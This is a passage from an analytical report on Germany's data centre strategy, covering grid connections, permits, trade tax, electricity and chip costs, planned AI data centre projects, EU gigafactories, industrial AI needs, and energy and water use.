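| Sites | Review of planning and permit procedures | Federal government, with operators | None |
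| Sites | More trade tax for host municipalities | Government examines a new formula | None |
| Technology | At least one AI gigafactory in Germany | German consortium applies, EU body selects | Decision expected in summer 2026 |
| Sovereignty | EU rules favouring European cloud and AI services | Commission proposes, Parliament and Council decide | Proposal expected in spring 2026 |
| Sovereignty | Cloud platform for AI in public administration | Federal government awards the contract | None |

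The government also plans to fund research on sustainable data centres, support European AI chips, expand AI computing for universities and help research centres buy quantum computers. All extra federal spending depends on the budget. The government intends to update the plan every year.

In many cases, the government promises only to examine something, start a dialogue or argue for a change in Brussels. In their commentary *Rechenzentrumsstrategie*, Fingerhuth and Wißmann (2026), two lawyers at Watson Farley & Williams, find many of the measures vague. Bitkom (2026) welcomed the targets but said the strategy was no "großer Wurf" (great leap). eco (2026), the internet industry's association, was pleased that the government was finally dealing with grid connections, but considered electricity prices and investment conditions unresolved.

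### From a site to a running data centre

An AI data centre with 100 MW of computers and average cooling needs a grid connection of about 140 MW, and getting that connection is the step most likely to stall the project. Developers of large batteries have asked the four transmission grid operators for connections totalling more than 100 gigawatts, which exceeds Germany's peak demand. Many of these batteries will probably never be built, but their applications can block capacity for years. The government changed the connection rules at the end of 2025 to stop this, and now wants to let grid operators reserve capacity for data centres and tie reservations to a project's progress.

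The company also competes with manufacturers for grid connections. A foundry that replaces its gas furnace with an electric one needs a larger connection, so a data centre meant to help industry can end up ahead of a factory in the queue. GDA, the association of data centre operators, reports that the Federal Network Agency has pointed to the growing gap between available and requested connections.

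A flexible connection agreement can shorten the wait. The company might start with 80 MW and accept limits when the grid is full, then grow as the operator adds lines. This suits AI training, which can pause for an hour, much better than it suits a service that controls robots. German law has allowed such agreements since 2025 but leaves the details to the parties, so the government wants model contracts.

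Next, the company needs permits from state and local authorities, including one for its emergency generators. The industry finds the procedures long and inconsistent, and the government concedes that many don't suit large campuses. A municipality may also have little reason to help, because Germany divides a company's trade tax among its locations mainly according to wages. If the company pays 1 percent of its wages at the data centre, the host municipality gets about 1 percent of the tax, however much land and power the building uses. Bitkom's *Trotz Kritik am Energieverbrauch* (September 2026) reports that the cabinet has approved a reform of the trade tax for data centres. It also reports that 66 percent of people surveyed would welcome a data centre where they live, although 88 percent thought data centres use too much energy.

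Electricity is the largest operating cost, and German prices are in the top third internationally. At the 2025 load, the data centre would use about 0.7 TWh a year, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour would cost it €7 million a year. AI chips cost far more. If the company installs 70,000 chips at an assumed €30,000 each and replaces them after five years, it spends €420 million a year. Paying five cents more per kilowatt-hour would add €35 million, or about 8 percent of that. For an AI data centre, waiting two years for a connection may well be worse than paying a high price for power.

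The chips come from non-European suppliers, and the strategy acknowledges that European alternatives can hardly compete with what it calls quasi-monopolies. German policy can do little about delivery times.

Finally, the data centre needs customers. Ordinary data centres find them easily. Bitkom's study cites a vacancy rate of 3 percent around Frankfurt, where more than a third of German capacity is located. Demand for AI computing is harder to predict, and the government admits that future needs are unclear. In 2025 Germany still had no large commercial data centre used only for AI, so investors had no local example to go by.

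### Projects and progress by December 2026

| Project | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Dummerstorf, Mecklenburg-Western Pomerania | about 1,000 MW | Under discussion in November 2025 |
| Nierstein, Rhineland-Palatinate | 480 MW | Planned in November 2025 |
| Lübbenau, Brandenburg (Schwarz Group) | probably most or all of the €11 billion that Wildberger cited | Opening due at the end of 2027 |
| Frankfurt region (Amazon Web Services) | €8.8 billion up to 2026 | Expansion of existing sites |
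| Rhineland lignite region (including Microsoft) | several large centres | In development |
| Munich (Deutsche Telekom and NVIDIA) | Industrial AI Cloud | Had customers by April 2026 |
| Jülich (Jupiter supercomputer) | among the world's most powerful | Running |

The Schwarz Group owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland. Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Boom lässt Strombedarf von Rechenzentren stark steigen* (2026) gives the date for Lübbenau, and Tech Europe's *Billions for new data centres* gives the amount for Frankfurt.

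Germany needs another 1,590 MW to meet the AI target. Dummerstorf and Nierstein together would provide 1,480 MW if both opened in time and served only AI. The target could therefore depend on a few very large projects, and Bitkom warns in its study that it is unclear whether companies will build everything they have announced.

Companies invested a record €23.5 billion in German data centres in 2026, 57 percent more than the year before, according to Bitkom's *KI-Boom treibt Rechenzentren in Deutschland* (2026). Bitkom put the centres' electricity use at about 23 TWh, which Rhein-Zeitung compares to the consumption of 6.5 million households. Electricity use rose 8 percent, while doubling capacity by the end of 2030 requires growth of 15 percent a year. Electricity use lags behind capacity because new halls fill gradually, so the gap doesn't prove that Germany is behind schedule. But in July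 Wildberger himself found the expansion too slow, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wildberger fordert mehr Rechenzentren für KI-Boom* (2026).

The government can't say precisely how much progress Germany has made towards its capacity targets. It told Die Linke that it has no complete list of data centres planned or under construction, partly because most are private. To give its measures time to work, it will first check progress at the end of the parliamentary term, which normally runs until early 2029. A large data centre started then couldn't open by 2030 unless its site already had a grid connection. An annual count of completed megawatts would be more useful, and Bitkom's yearly studies could supply most of the data.

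### The United States, China and the EU's gigafactories

Bitkom (2024) estimated that data centre capacity in the United States would grow from 48 gigawatts in 2024 to about 95 in 2030. That is an increase of almost 8 gigawatts a year, more than Germany's entire target of 6. The estimate is two years old, and Bitkom says in its latest release that the United States and China are extending their lead. stol.it's *Europa bleibt bei Rechenleistung hinter USA und China*, which also reports Bitkom figures, gives 28 gigawatts for all of Europe in 2030. Germany would have about a fifth of that if it met its target. It is already Europe's largest data centre location, though only average for the size of its economy.

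The EU hopes to catch up by building AI gigafactories, very large data centres for training and running AI models. The German government promised to support at least one in Germany, led by a private German operator. EuroHPC, the EU's joint organisation for supercomputing, was to choose up to five sites in summer 2026, but at the end of July it was still preparing the call for applications. When EU leaders met in Dublin on 13 November, von der Leyen spoke of plans for seven gigafactories costing about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026).

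If a German consortium wins, the federal government will guarantee to buy computing time from it. This reduces the risk that the gigafactory stands half empty, but transfers part of that risk to taxpayers. The gigafactory would have about 100,000 AI chips. If each chip needs 1 to 2 kW, including its share of the server, together they would need 100 to 200 MW, or 6 to 13 percent of the additional AI capacity Germany wants. Fox, Privitera and Schnitzer, writing for the research centre KIRA, point out that even with a gigafactory Germany would expand less ambitiously than France, the United Kingdom, India, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates.

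Merz also wanted the Cloud and AI Development Act, an EU law that he expected the Commission to propose at the end of May, to provide effective incentives for investment in data centres. His government also wants common criteria for "sovereign" cloud services, easier public purchasing from European providers and binding requirements for European content in data centres. The content requirements could slow construction or raise its cost if operators have to use European components where the best products come from elsewhere. The law would also need the approval of Parliament and Council, and a data centre due to open in 2030 needs a site and a grid connection well before then.

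### How much of it factories need

Much industrial AI hardly needs data centres. A camera that finds faulty castings can use a small model on a computer next to the conveyor belt, where it responds faster and keeps working if the internet connection fails. If 200,000 German production lines each had a 500-watt computer for such tasks, the computers would need 100 MW in total, equal to about 6 percent of the planned increase.

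Other uses do need a lot of computing. Deutsche Telekom's *Hanover Trade Fair 2026* (2026) reports that the engineering company EDAG signed a contract at the fair to run its simulation platform on Telekom's cloud and use the Industrial AI Cloud. EDAG wants to offer smaller manufacturers access through the platform. The Dresden company Wandelbots uses the same AI cloud to combine data from different production sites and train robots, so that engineers don't have to program each one separately. Telekom is describing its own customers and gives no measured savings. But the examples show how a medium-sized company might buy a few weeks of simulation and training, then run the finished model on a much smaller machine.

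Language models that write control code or answer technicians' questions also run mostly in data centres. Bitkom (2025) reports that one in four German companies uses AI from the cloud, and it expects almost half to do so within five years. But these data centres don't have to be in Germany. An engineer won't notice if an answer takes a few hundredths of a second longer because it comes from Sweden, and the government notes that operators prefer to train models where electricity is cheap. Capacity in Germany is more valuable where a machine needs an immediate response, or where a company won't let its production data leave the country.

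The government's two targets don't distinguish between these uses. A data center that trains robots counts the same as one that generates advertising videos, and the strategy reserves no share of capacity for manufacturers. Factories could still benefit if more supply lowers prices, but a foreign cloud provider may set the same price across Europe.

How much capacity Germany needs also depends on what it wants to do with AI. Fox and colleagues set out three strategies for the end of 2028. One, using AI only in parts of the economy, would take 0.8 gigawatts. Another, using it throughout the economy and also training leading models in Germany, would take 5.9 gigawatts. If capacity grows steadily towards the target, Germany would have about 1.2 gigawatts by then, which is enough for the first strategy but far too little for the second.

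Merz said in Hanover that computing capacity and language models are not enough. That applies particularly to the foundry with two pump failures a year, because a data centre in Brandenburg does not give it more data or people who know how to use the data. The shortage of computing power matters more to companies that develop models for industry and to the research institutes that work with them.

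### Electricity, water and public money

Euronews' *Deutschlands Rechenzentren* (2026) reports that critics object to how much electricity and water new data centres use, and to the American companies behind many of them. Bitkom calls this consumption "relatively low", according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Mehr Rechenzentren* (2026). That is defensible for electricity at the national level, since data centres use about 4 percent of the total, but a single large project can take all the spare capacity of a local grid. Water use depends mainly on the cooling system, and the government wants the EU to include water use in a planned label for data centres.

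In its July reply, the government called German data centres comparatively efficient, citing their average PUE of 1.43. Die Linke had pointed out that a data centre's PUE can improve even when its consumption rises. A data centre that uses 100 units of electricity for computers and 43 for everything else has a PUE of 1.43. If it installs wasteful servers that use 120 units and the rest stays at 43, its PUE improves to 1.36. The government plans no measures aimed solely at the computers' consumption, because operators already have a financial interest in saving energy. That interest is stronger for a company that runs its own machines than for a colocation operator whose tenants pay for the electricity.

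Operators must also cover all their electricity use with renewable power from January 2027, but only on balance, so a data centre can buy certificates for solar power and still draw electricity from a gas plant on a winter night. The government adds that EU emissions trading covers the electricity, which ensures that Germany meets its climate targets "precisely". This claim is too strong, because the emissions cap applies to the EU as a whole. More demand from data centres doesn't increase total emissions under the cap, but it can raise the price of emission permits and therefore electricity costs for factories.

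Die Linke criticised the planned changes to the Energy Efficiency Act because operators could withhold important information from the public. The government replied that EU law allows this to protect trade secrets. Bitkom (2026) also criticised the changes, calling for more practical requirements and common European rules. The government promised "more pragmatic" PUE requirements in March but described them as "even stricter" in July, though it also said it would make some other rules more practical.

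The government says it has no programme specifically for building private data centres and that no company has received such funding since it took office. It has set aside up to €5 million in 2026 for a European project on distributed computing, and its draft budget for 2027 provides €80 million. But data centres also benefit from general support, including faster tax write-offs and federal subsidies that lower grid charges. If the Commission agrees to compensate them for carbon costs as well, they will receive a form of aid designed for industries that might otherwise leave the EU.
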